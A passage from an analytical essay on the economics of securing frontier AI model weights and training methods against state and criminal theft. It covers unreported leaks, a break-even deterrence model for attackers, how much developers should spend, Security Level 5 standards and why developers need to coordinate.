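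### Thefts that nobody has reported

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Both can be true because someone with permission to hold the weights can leak them without a break-in.

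The single-target model predicts that states would find operations by dedicated teams worthwhile, but none of the incidents described here is known to be one. Such operations may have happened without becoming public. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never been made public. Even an apparently simple attack can stay secret for more than a year. OpenAI told its employees about the 2023 intrusion in April of that year, but the public learned of it only in July 2024. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* reports that the company hadn't informed the FBI either.

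The absence of reported thefts of model weights can't distinguish rare theft from fairly common theft, or show whether thefts became more frequent as models became more valuable. Ten developers over three years make 30 developer-years. If every theft became public, a record of none would make it unlikely (a probability of 5% or less) that thefts averaged more than one per developer every ten years. If only one theft in five became public, the same record would be compatible with an average of one per developer every two years.

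The apparent increase in incidents in 2026 is just as hard to interpret. Attacks may have increased, or there may have been more AI companies to attack and more journalists writing about them. Companies also choose how to describe their breaches. OpenAI and Mistral had an incentive to say that attackers missed their most valuable assets, and outsiders can't check whether that is true.

### States that follow orders

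Critics can object that governments don't choose targets by expected value. An intelligence agency follows a mandate, may lose any budget it doesn't spend, and answers to politicians who may want a company's secrets because a rival country is proud of that company. The agency may also leave a promising target alone because a diplomatic visit is coming up.

I think this objection is right about motives, and it weakens the predictions about deterrence. Suppose a government orders an OC5 team to get the weights and gives it $1 billion, whatever the weights are worth. At a break-even value of $500 million, a team that spends the whole budget succeeds 86% of the time instead of 50%. To hold it to 50%, the developer has to raise the break-even value to $1.44 billion. The team won't give up even if the break-even value exceeds V, because it isn't trying to make a profit.

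Other predictions still hold. The formula for a fixed budget doesn't contain V, so it applies whether an agency follows orders or weighs costs. An agency short of skilled people also has to choose how to use them, and the fixed-budget rule works if V stands for the priority politicians give each target. A developer can therefore plan for attackers' capabilities without knowing their motives. RAND's classes are useful for this because they describe teams and budgets without specifying motives.

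To test the fixed-budget rule on states, researchers would need the politicians' priorities in writing from before an attack, and governments rarely release those.

### Secrets that are not substitutes

Another objection is that developers don't hold copies of the same secret. One may have a withheld model with unusual hacking skills, while another may have a better training method or a government customer. A state might want all of these secrets, and to know how far each developer has got. Stealing from one developer then wouldn't reduce the value of stealing from the next, so the prediction that attackers choose the least protected developer would fail.

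The prediction depends on what the attacker wants to steal. Weights of similar public models are fairly close substitutes, since a state that has one gains little from another. Training methods are much less interchangeable, because a thief can combine one developer's method with another's. They can also be very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

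Developers can also be partial substitutes as targets. If a second success is worth even a little, an attacker may spend some of his time on a harder target, so the developers with the best security should expect some attacks even if less secure developers have similar models. A developer with a unique model should expect attackers to keep trying no matter how weak its rivals' security is.

### What developers should spend

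A developer facing several classes of attacker can gain a lot from security that falls short of complete deterrence, although the defender in an earlier example did best by deterring the attack completely. Suppose the developer would lose $500 million if its weights were stolen. Raising its break-even value from $1.25 million to $25 million saves an expected $335 million per OC4 operation, but only $12 million per OC5 operation, which would still succeed 97.5% of the time. Going from $25 million to $500 million saves another $155 million per OC4 operation and $237 million per OC5 operation.

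The most sensible order is therefore to stop cheap attacks first and then decide whether OC5 attacks are likely enough to justify the rest. The developer should also include public harm in its loss if it can. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that a thief could strip the safeguards from stolen weights and distribute the model. The developer would bear only part of the damage, so it will probably spend too little on security if it counts only its own losses.

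A frontier AI developer can't wait for evidence of an OC5 attack before it starts preparing. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for Security Level 5, which RAND defined as protection that could plausibly stop most OC5 operations. The standard begins with changes to buildings, hardware and organisation that developers have to plan years ahead. A developer that expects its models to be worth ten times as much in three years should plan for the attackers those models will attract. If that expectation is wrong, the developer will have spent money on security it didn't need and slowed its research by strictly separating staff and projects.

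Money spent guarding the weights does little to protect methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend giving fewer people complete knowledge of a project, so that an attacker learns less from one bribe or stolen laptop. Developers also need to extend their security budgets to suppliers, since guarding the company itself helps little if its cloud provider is much easier to break into.

### Why developers need to coordinate

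In the example with three developers, the strongest could help most by paying to improve the weakest one's security. Raising the weakest developer's break-even value from $50 million to $200 million would cut the attacker's chance of getting an equivalent model from 95% to 80%. But a developer that cares only about its own weights may prefer a rival with weak security, because the attacker will target that rival first. Voluntary cooperation is therefore likely to be insufficient, and a minimum standard would have to cover every developer with a comparable model, including those in other countries.

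Developers have better reasons to cooperate on shared software and suppliers. A company that finds a poisoned package can warn the others before the attackers reach them, and a joint inspection of a cloud provider costs less than ten separate ones. Sharing details of an attack also shortens the time that the attacker's tools remain useful. Companies may still hesitate to share because the details can embarrass them or help a competitor.

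Companies may not be able to protect themselves against OC5 attacks alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some of the strictest measures for protecting methods might be impossible without government help. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who co-wrote both RAND reports, proposes a national programme to reach that level. Public funding makes sense because a theft would harm people outside the company, but a programme limited to one country's largest developers could push attackers towards smaller or foreign ones with similar models.
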